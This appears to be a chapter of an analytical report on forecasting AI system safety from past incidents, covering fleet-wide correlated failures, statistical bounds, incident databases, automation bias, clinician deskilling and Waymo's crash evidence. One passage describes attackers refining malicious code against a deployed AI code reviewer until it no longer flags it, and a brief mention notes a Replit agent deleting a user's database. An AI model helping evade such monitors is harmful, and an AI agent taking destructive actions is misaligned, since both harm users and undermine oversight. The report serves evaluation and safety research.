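Suppose that 1,000 people drive up to a confusing lane closure, and each has a 1% chance of entering it by mistake. About ten will enter, usually between 4 and 16. Now suppose that 1,000 cars share software that has a 1% chance of misreading that layout. There is a 99% chance that none will enter and a 1% chance that all will. The average is ten in both cases. Real fleets fall between these two cases, because cars arrive at different angles and in different traffic.

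An average can therefore hide much of the risk. Road crews can deal with ten stray cars over a month more easily than with hundreds in one night. A trial may also look perfect for a long time and then fail badly everywhere at once, for instance after an update. All 3,067 cars in the December 2025 recall had the school bus defect.

Copying also makes it possible to repair a whole fleet quickly. On 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove into it at reduced speed. Waymo restricted all its vehicles the same day. After one person drives into floodwater, no government could stop all its other drivers from doing the same within hours. But a fast repair helps only if it works, and the school bus and freeway repairs worked only partly at best.

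### When other people adapt

In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Nobody could have learned this from records of human driving, since a driver would get out and remove the cone.

Fixing one fault can make an attack easier. Hogan asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. The more reliably a car obeys hand signals, the more easily an impostor can direct it, unless the car also recognises impostors well. Human drivers can be fooled too, but a trick that fools one Waymo will probably fool the others, and people can share it online.

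The problem is more serious for security software. Suppose a company tests an AI code reviewer on past attempts to slip malicious code into its product. The attackers wrote that code to get past people. Once the company deploys the reviewer, an attacker can buy access to the same tool and rewrite the code until the tool no longer flags it. The reviewer could then catch a far smaller share of deliberate attacks than the test suggested, while still catching about the same share of honest mistakes. Even if perfectly run, Datadog's replay of old incidents could not have measured how well Codex resists an attacker who has practised against it.

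### Putting a limit on the unseen

Testing can limit how often a failure happens even if nobody has ever seen it. Suppose that each trial has the same probability *p* of failure and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n*

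If a system makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A car that has handled 1,000 lane closures without an error might still get as many as one in 333 wrong. The approximation is good for large *n* and slightly too high for small *n*.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the road at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars kill people no more often than that, a developer would need

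*3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles*

without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

Fleets have since grown. At the same pace, Waymo's 4,488 cars would cover the distance in less than four months, though real cars also have to charge and wait for passengers. The method's main advantage is that nobody has to predict what will go wrong, because a death counts whether or not engineers anticipated the fault that caused it.

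Good systems are also likely to fail the test. A car exactly as safe as the average driver has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has only a 22% chance. If one death occurs, the developer needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Failing the test therefore shows that the developer needs more data, not that its cars are dangerous.

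A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that the rule assumes *p* stays the same, while developers keep changing the software. Koopman points out that if the school bus failures were new in autumn 2025, the safe miles before them were driven on different software. Waymo confirms that this particular behaviour began with the August release. Waymo began to replace that release after 77 days. Even if all 3,067 cars had run it nonstop at 25 mph for all 77 days, they would have covered only about 142 million miles, roughly half of what Kalra and Paddock's test requires.

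After each update, developers have to argue for counting some but not all of the miles driven on earlier versions, and their argument depends on what the update changed. Much of the earlier evidence still applies because most of the software carries over.

The trials must also be relevant. Miles driven during the summer holidays provide almost no evidence about how the cars handle school buses, so for that failure *n* should be the number of stopped buses the cars met. The trials must be reasonably independent too. If 1,000 cars with the same software pass the same row of cones on the same night, they may provide little more evidence than a single trial. Attackers completely violate these assumptions because they look for the conditions in which the system fails.

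The rule also helps interpret the lack of collisions in Waymo's recalls. Austin documented 19 illegal school bus passings by the end of November 2025, and none led to a crash. By the exact formula, the chance of a crash per passing could still be as high as 15%. For the 11 closed-lane incidents, the upper limit is 24%. The true figures are probably much lower, since Waymo says its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. But that reasoning is based on how the cars work, and 19 incidents are too few to test it. Claims Journal reports that in one Austin case, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street.

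Cruise estimated in its recall after the 2023 crash that a similar collision might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A developer would have needed 30 million to 300 million miles of driving to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, by the rule of three. A company that relies on road testing to find such failures will often first see them on public roads.

### Databases of AI incidents

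Developers can also learn from other people's failures. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems have caused harm. Its founders modelled it partly on aviation's incident records, according to *When AI Systems Fail*, the Partnership on AI post that introduced it. In one entry, a camera system in China publicly shamed a woman for jaywalking after detecting her picture on the side of a bus. An engineer working on a self-driving car could use that case to test whether the car mistakes pictures of people for people.

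The best use of an incident database is to decide which failures to test for. One credible report is enough to establish that a kind of failure can happen, and an engineer can add a test for it without knowing how common it is.

The database doesn't record how often AI is used, so it cannot show the rate of incidents. When it was launched, a search for "policing" returned 14 incidents, but nobody had counted how often police forces had used AI. If incidents double while the use of AI triples, the rate falls by a third, but the database will show only the doubling. It also cannot show that AI usually fails, because it leaves out the uses that caused no incident.

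Such a collection has selection effects of its own. People submit incidents from the popular, trade and academic press, so a case that no journalist or researcher noticed is unlikely to appear. The press is more likely to report a driverless taxi stuck at a junction than a human driver stuck there. Reporting also differs between cities. Koopman notes that Austin's reports came mainly from cameras on its buses, while Atlanta's depended on somebody seeing the car. Austin's 19 violations and Atlanta's six therefore do not show that Waymos behaved worse in Austin.

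Companies often know more about incidents than the press, but may have reasons to keep quiet. Cruise later admitted to US prosecutors that it had left the dragging of a pedestrian out of a report to NHTSA. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) finds that independent databases often lack the information needed to learn from an incident, and that industry and government have not contributed enough. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society. As of July 2025, there was also no agreed definition of an AI incident, so two databases could give different totals for the same year.

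By November 2025, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted rules requiring incident reports for general-purpose AI, although the European rules were not yet in force. Wei and Heim praise NASA's voluntary reporting scheme for aviation, partly because NASA does not regulate airlines and so can more easily win the trust of people who report.

Compulsory reports would make the count of incidents more complete, but calculating a rate also requires knowing how much the systems were used. In driving, researchers can divide the crashes that US companies must report by the miles their cars have driven. For an AI coding agent, the equivalent of miles would be the number of tasks it carried out with permission to change a live system. Replit could count those tasks for its own agent, but someone who read in the news about the deletion of Lemkin's database could not tell whether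 such deletions happen once in a thousand tasks or once in a hundred million.

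## How people's behaviour changes once the system is in use

When engineers replay a past incident, they add the system and keep everything else as it was. The people in the replay are as alert and skilled as before and do the same amount of work, but all of that can change once a real system is in use. In the invented example at the start, an advisory system cut incidents from 100 to 70, but only if people still made all 380 of their rescues. If they watched a little less closely and missed 30 of those, or about 8%, there would be 100 incidents again.

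### What automation leaves for people to do

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer who considers human operators unreliable tries to remove them, but leaves them the tasks he or she does not know how to automate. The operators then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

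Monitoring an automated process and taking over when it fails are both harder than they sound. Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot watch for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators have to take over when something has already gone wrong, and doing so requires practice they no longer get. An experienced operator can change the output of a process with a few smooth adjustments, but after years of only watching may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does.

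Operators also need to know how the plant has been running. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. AI trials today could depend on older skills in the same way. Most of the senior doctors and engineers who take part learned their work without AI, so a trial may not predict how well the same system will perform with people who have always worked with AI.

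Designers have often divided work using lists of what people do better and what machines do better. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that this cannot work, because it treats a machine as a substitute for one part of a person's job. In their view, automation transforms the job and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. People who argue from past human error rely on the same substitution when they replace the person's mistake with the machine's output and assume that nothing else changes. The critique does not establish that the changes are harmful, however, so their effects have to be measured.

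### A wrong answer from Michigan

Human error can move from one person to another. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. There was no crash, but the incident came eight weeks after Waymo had finished updating its software to fix the fault behind its school-bus recall. According to the NTSB, the car was empty, and its software sent the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", although the bus still had its stop arms out.

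Human mistakes can still affect a driverless car. In Austin, a person more than a thousand miles away misinformed one about whether a bus's signals were on. The city's records of human drivers contain no mistakes of this kind, because those drivers check the signals themselves.

NTSB was still investigating the cause when School Bus Fleet ran a headline saying the agency had determined that human error led to the passing. Like the 94% figure for crashes, the headline attributed the incident to the last human action before it. It would be just as reasonable to ask why one wrong word was enough to make the car proceed.

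Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The company requires them to have driving licences and tests them for colour blindness. But a driver approaching a school bus can watch it slow down and its lights come on, whereas an assistant may first see the scene when the car's question arrives. The assistant would then have the same problem as Bainbridge's operators, who had to act before they knew what the plant had been doing. The NTSB has not said why the assistant in this case answered wrongly, so this is only one possible explanation.

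To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to know how many questions assistants answer and how many they get wrong. In February 2026 the US senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how often people intervene, and a report from his office describes the assistants' role as "important and little-understood". Even a small error rate could matter. If the cars sent a question at one stopped bus in ten, and assistants wrongly sent the car on in 2% of those cases, they would cause two illegal passings for every 1,000 stopped buses, which a test of the software alone would miss.

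### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency of people to follow an automated system's output even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the patients.

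Three other doctors graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If those averages cover all six cases, and the errors lowered scores only on the three altered ones, doctors given flawed advice scored about 28 points lower on those three. Participants could choose whether to consult the AI, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

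The trial had no group working without AI, so it shows that doctors did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better alone. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, though it did not fully protect the doctors. A good system would not make serious errors in half of its cases.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that used a lower error rate. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

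| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The overall damage depends on how often the system is wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in those 40 cases, the inexperienced radiologists averaged about 62% correct. If only 5% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would get 77% right. But their behaviour might change. Bainbridge warned that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. So a more accurate system could make fewer errors while its users catch a smaller share of them.

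These results do not mean that doctors should work without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that did have a baseline. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the baseline. People can also err by ignoring correct advice, as when radiologists dismiss correct computer marks on mammograms.

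### Skills that fade

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations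 to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used AI. Comparing these only with the examinations done without AI in the same period would suggest that AI had raised detection by about 3 points. But detection with AI was still about 3 points lower than it had been at the same centres before AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. If using AI really had worsened the doctors' unaided performance, the comparison within the later period would count the recovery of part of that loss as a benefit of AI.

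Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent benefit in such trials may arise because doctors in the control groups had grown used to AI and did worse without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking which of those doctors had used AI.

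The Polish result is uncertain. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Busier doctors may also have spent less time on each inspection, but the researchers had no data on inspection times to test this. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are arguably the more important ones to catch.

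A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI during colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

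| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations, they were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss of skill might therefore be temporary, or it might mostly be a habit of relaxing when the software is usually there.

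The Norwegian trial also does not rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. For the inexperienced doctors, the last phase came on average about 17 months after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Together, the two studies make a permanent collapse in skill look unlikely, but a hospital whose AI fails for a day should not assume that its doctors will work as well as they did before they had the AI.

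### More activity

A system can make each operation safer and still be followed by more incidents, because people may do more of the activity. The total is

*incidents = amount of activity × incidents per unit of activity*

If a system cuts the incident rate by a share *r*, total incidents fall only if activity grows by less than *r ÷ (1 − r)*. For a cut of 22%, the limit is 28%.

The invented software company makes 100,000 code changes and has 50 incidents a year. Suppose its AI reviewer prevents all 11 of the incidents it flags, but the company also gives its engineers an AI coding tool and they make twice as many changes. If the new changes are as risky as the old ones, incidents rise from 50 to 78. The reviewer's warnings also double, to about 10,000. If engineers still have 835 hours a year to check them, they can spend five minutes on each instead of ten, and may miss some of the 22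 warnings that flag real incidents.

Twice as many changes may bring customers twice as many improvements, and the company might accept 78 small outages in return. But managers who approved the reviewer because they expected 39 would be surprised.

Judging by the number of cars in its recalls, Waymo's fleet grew by close to half between December 2025 and November 2026. In February 2026 its cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. A Waymo ride can make the roads safer if it replaces a trip in a less safe human-driven car, but it adds traffic if the passenger would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home. Like taxis with human drivers, but unlike private cars, driverless taxis also add traffic by travelling empty between passengers, as the one in Austin was.

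Activity can fall as well as rise once a system is in use. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* cites a study at five centres of a decision-support tool built into patients' electronic records. The tool reduced CT scans by 6–10% among doctors who ordered many and slightly increased them among doctors who ordered few. A trial in Calgary found no significant effect. An increase may also have nothing to do with the system, as the extra patients at the Polish centres illustrate.

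People may take bigger risks because they feel protected, an effect researchers have looked for in drivers with anti-lock brakes. An engineer who expects an AI reviewer to catch mistakes might test a change less thoroughly. The reviewer would then receive a different mix of changes from the one in the company's past incidents.

### When people get better

The changes can also help. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection rates did not decline after they began using AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas appeared to learn faster. Doctors may learn from marks on the screen what an easily missed growth looks like, just as an engineer can learn from a reviewer's comment how to avoid a bug. But Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors might have improved over three years without AI. In their own trial,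 they expected the benefit of AI to last after it was removed, but found no clear evidence that it did.

People also find ways to make imperfect systems work. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an "indispensable asset", without which few of the usual safety measures would succeed. Operators learn where a system is weak, and companies can change how it requests help. After the Austin incidents, Waymo worked with the school district on tests to better understand the buses' lighting patterns, according to School Bus Fleet. A replay of old incidents cannot include this learning, so it can underestimate a system as well as overestimate it.

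### Measuring people and system together

An advisory system should be judged by how well people perform with it, which can be better or worse than the people or the system would do alone. Suppose doctors judge 900 of 1,000 cases correctly by themselves, and an AI system is right in 95% of the cases they get right and 95% of the cases they get wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right alone | 855 | 45 |
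| Doctor wrong alone | 95 | 5 |

A replay of the 100 human errors covers only the bottom row. It would show that the AI is right in 95 of them, which suggests that errors could fall from 100 to 5. If the doctors accept 80% of the AI's good corrections, but abandon their correct judgement in 40% of the 45 cases where only the AI is wrong, they correct 76 errors and make 18 new ones, so errors fall to 42. That is better than the doctors alone (100) or the AI alone (50), but much worse than the replay suggested. The record omits the 45 cases in which automation bias can do harm, because the doctors got them right.

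To measure the system's actual effect, researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without it and count all the errors in each group, whether a person or the system made them. They should also record how long the work takes. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer.

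An overall average can hide what happens when the system fails. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Automation helps when it is correct and hurts when it fails, so researchers should also report results separately for cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong. If it is wrong in 1% of cases, a trial with 1,000 cases will contain only about ten of its errors. A simulation can include more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes one designed to measure diagnostic accuracy and over-reliance before doctors use an assistant on real patients. But the simulated errors have to be fairly rare, because people who often see a system fail will stop trusting it and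 check it more carefully than they would in practice.

The Polish results also suggest a reason not to compare the same doctors with and without the system on alternate days. Researchers could instead assign the system to some hospitals and not others, so that doctors in the control group never get used to it. Hospitals that already have the system can still check whether doctors' skills are fading by switching it off for a random sample of examinations. Bainbridge similarly proposed that operators in industrial plants take manual control for a short period in each shift to stay in practice.

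## Autonomous driving: from reconstructed crashes to measured crash rates

Waymo's driverless taxis are an unusually good test of a forecast based on past accidents. In 2021 the company published a detailed replay of fatal crashes, and it has since published crash and mileage data from more than 270 million miles without a human driver. The forecast has held up well so far, although its most impressive number was the weakest part of the evidence.

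### Ten years of fatal crashes in one city

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano et al., 2021), a study by Waymo researchers, began with all 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo already ran driverless taxis in much of the city. The researchers obtained usable records for 92 crashes and dropped one because the road had changed too much. They considered replacing up to two road users in each crash with a simulated Waymo, 166 road users in all. They excluded 56 whom a Waymo could not have replaced, including 29 motorcyclists and 17 pedestrians, and another 19 because Waymo had no suitable map or the speed limit was above 45 mph. That left 91 drivers in 72 crashes, about two-thirds of the original 107.

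An outside engineering firm reconstructed how each vehicle had moved, using police reports, photographs, witness statements and any available data from the cars' recorders. The engineers did not know that Waymo was involved or what the reconstructions were for, so they had no reason to adjust uncertain speeds or distances in the company's favour. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's latest software, which received simulated sensor data with realistic range and delays.

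Swapping the drivers without changing anything else would have avoided some crashes by luck. If the original driver had been speeding, a Waymo obeying the limit might reach the junction after the other car had gone. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted, and started the Waymo far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle. They also assumed that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the crash, even if the real one had braked. They ran each simulation five times and reported the worst outcome.

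In each crash they identified an initiator, who made the first unexpected move, and in most cases a responder, who had to react to it. For example, a driver who turns left in front of oncoming traffic is the initiator, and the oncoming driver is the responder.

| Driver replaced by Waymo | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
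| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all four of the less severe crashes, another vehicle turned left across the Waymo's path at the last moment. Braking cut the impact speed from the original driver's 39 mph to 13 mph in one case, but only from 43 to 35 mph in another. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, which the driver in front can do little about. The Waymo was waiting at a red light in one, pulling away on green in another, and driving at a steady speed in the third.

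### A perfect score that most people would match

Waymo still cites the 100% result on its safety data page. The descriptions of the 52 crashes show what the software had to do to achieve it.

| What the original driver did | Simulations |
|---|---|
| Turned left or crossed traffic without right of way | 24 |
| Ran a red light | 13 |
| Drifted out of lane or lost control | 10 |
| Failed to give way to a pedestrian | 2 |
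| Ran into a vehicle stopped at a red light | 2 |
| Drove off with a skateboarder holding on | 1 |

A car that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will avoid 23 of these crashes without any skill in emergencies. The 24 turns and crossings are a better test, because the software had to judge gaps in traffic. But it didn't need to brake hard or swerve in any of the 52 simulations.

Most human drivers would also have avoided these crashes. The initiators are in the sample because they made a mistake that killed someone, which drivers very rarely do. If one driver in 1,000 would have made the same mistake in the same situation, and the researchers had replaced all 52 initiators with randomly chosen drivers, there would be a 95% chance that all of them avoided the crash. By the formula behind the rule of three, 52 successes are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.6%, which would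 be far too high for a maneuver as routine as a left turn. The perfect score therefore cannot show that Waymo's software starts fewer crashes than people do. As Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, the sample also omits any crashes the software might start in ways people don't.

The responder simulations are more informative, because the red-light runner or the turning car would have appeared whoever was driving. But the software avoided 20 of the 32 crashes without hard braking or swerving, so it is unclear why the original drivers crashed. The researchers suggest that some may have been distracted. The reconstructions may also have been inaccurate. Police reports seldom recorded the surrounding traffic, so the simulated Waymo may have had a clearer view than the original driver.

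Scanlon and colleagues list several other limits. They simulated only one version of each crash and assumed average sensor performance. In some simulations, the car only narrowly avoided a collision, so a small change in speed or position could have caused one. Most of the cars in the crashes from 2008 to 2017 lacked automatic emergency braking, which could have prevented some of the crashes without a driverless system. They also warn against treating the results as a comprehensive estimate of the effect on safety.

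### Comparison with an attentive driver

Excluding the three rear-end crashes, the Waymo had some chance to avoid the collision in 36 of the responder simulations, and in 16 of those it needed an emergency response. In *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested a computer model of a human driver on those 16. The model represents a driver who has a human response time but is never drunk or tired and always watches the developing conflict, which no real person does consistently.

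Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes, and the model of an attentive driver prevented 10. The software reduced the total risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model. A difference of two crashes out of 16 is only modest evidence that the software reacts better than an attentive person. If an attentive person could have prevented most of these crashes, much of the software's advantage over the original drivers may come from paying attention.

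The model started each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. The comparison therefore measures only reactions, and the model benefits from any caution in the software's earlier driving. A real attentive driver might have approached the junction faster, or noticed something earlier and slowed down. The researchers could not use this model in the other 20 cases because the Waymo never got into a conflict.

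Regulators have adopted a similar standard. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2023) describes a United Nations regulation that forbids automated lane-keeping systems from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. Under the regulation, a collision is preventable if a skilled and attentive human driver would avoid it in simulation.

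### What happened on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions in crashes and the number of crashes avoided, so readers can estimate the crash counts.

| Crashes involving | Human benchmark for the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
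|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The first row is based on only three serious crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance alone. The count could also rise, because Waymo classifies serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as unknown until it obtains the report. Two more serious crashes would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 91%.

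Waymo builds the human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. The benchmark includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's records cover only its own vehicles in a collision, so comparing them with human crashes per mile would make its cars look nearly twice as dangerous as they are.

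The company then raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the 32% that Blincoe and colleagues estimated never reach police records, but does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates are generally higher in dense districts. After these adjustments, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.56. Waymo's percentage reduction is larger in San Francisco mainly because the human crash rate there is so much higher.

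The comparison leaves out some harm because it counts only crashes in which the Waymo itself made contact with something. This restriction matches police data, which also omit vehicles that made no contact. If a Waymo stopped suddenly and two cars behind it collided without touching it, the crash would not count.

### Disputes over the benchmark

Teoh and colleagues, who did not work for Waymo, reached a similar result by screening crash reports from 2021 to 2024 for crashes that people would have reported to the police. Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as the company's own figure.

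The results for individual cities agree less well. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. The San Francisco reduction may be smaller because Teoh and colleagues compared Waymos with drivers across the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. They also counted crashes without injuries, so their city figures are not directly comparable with Waymo's own.

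Quartz reports calls for more independent evaluations, since much of the evidence comes from Waymo or from studies with its partners. Even Teoh and colleagues had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. If the company overstated its mileage, its crash rate would look too low in both analyses. But for this error to account for the whole 82% reduction, the true mileage would have to be less than a fifth of what Waymo reports.

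Another objection is that driverless cars often have nobody inside to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined federal reports from all operators of automated cars. Among the more serious driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, 28% injured somebody, compared with 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. But about half of the driverless cars were empty. When they had passengers, 44% of the crashes injured somebody, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

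These objections can substantially lower the estimated reduction in injury crashes, but they don't come close to eliminating it. Without the correction for under-reporting, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. If instead every Waymo had carried passengers, and its injury crashes had increased in line with Jang's figures, the reduction would be about 72%. Both changes together give about 59%. This calculation is rough, since trips with passengers may follow different routes and Jang's data include other companies. It probably also understates the reduction, because some human crashes certainly go unreported. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that the reduction in airbag crashes was also 82%.

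Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects to the benchmark, arguing that being safer than humans is better than nothing but not good enough. If drunk and distracted drivers were responsible for half of the human injury crashes but drove hardly any of the miles, Waymo's reduction compared with everyone else would be 64% instead of 82%. Nobody can calculate the real figure reliably, because mileage data do not record who was sober.

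Insurance data allow a comparison with drivers of newer cars, who crash less than average. *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest generation human driven vehicles* analyses liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo, which carried out the research with the insurer Swiss Re, says its cars generated 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

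### How the forecast compares with the result

Waymo's software avoided the crash in 84 of the 91 simulations (92%) run by Scanlon and colleagues. The researchers did not predict a crash rate, but if Waymos faced the same mix of situations as the drivers they replaced and caused no new kinds of crash, they should be in about 92% fewer such crashes per mile. The measured reduction in serious-injury crashes is 95% overall and 90% in Phoenix, which is the closest match to the simulations because the area includes Chandler. The Phoenix figure amounts to about one crash where the benchmark implies nine or ten.

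The pattern by crash type also matches fairly well. The measured figures below are for crashes with any injury, which are common enough to break down by type.

| Type of crash | Avoided in the replay | Human benchmark on the road | Waymo on the road | Measured reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 53 of 57 | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93 | 7 | 93% |
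| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Front-to-rear | 2 of 5 | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least, as the replay suggested they would. They make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. In the simulations, the software avoided both crashes in which the original driver had run into the vehicle ahead, but none of the three in which another vehicle hit its car from behind. Every two-car rear-end crash has one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle, so if a Waymo never hit the car ahead but other drivers hit it as often as they hit anyone else, its involvement in these crashes would fall by 50%, close to the measured 48%.

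That match is partly luck, since the forecast comes from five simulations. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymos ran into other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles ran into Waymos 40% less often. Averaging those two figures would give a reduction of about 65% for the crashes in their study. The replay got the direction right but did not show that drivers would hit Waymos from behind less often. The 40% figure is also evidence against the idea that Waymos provoke such crashes by braking unexpectedly.

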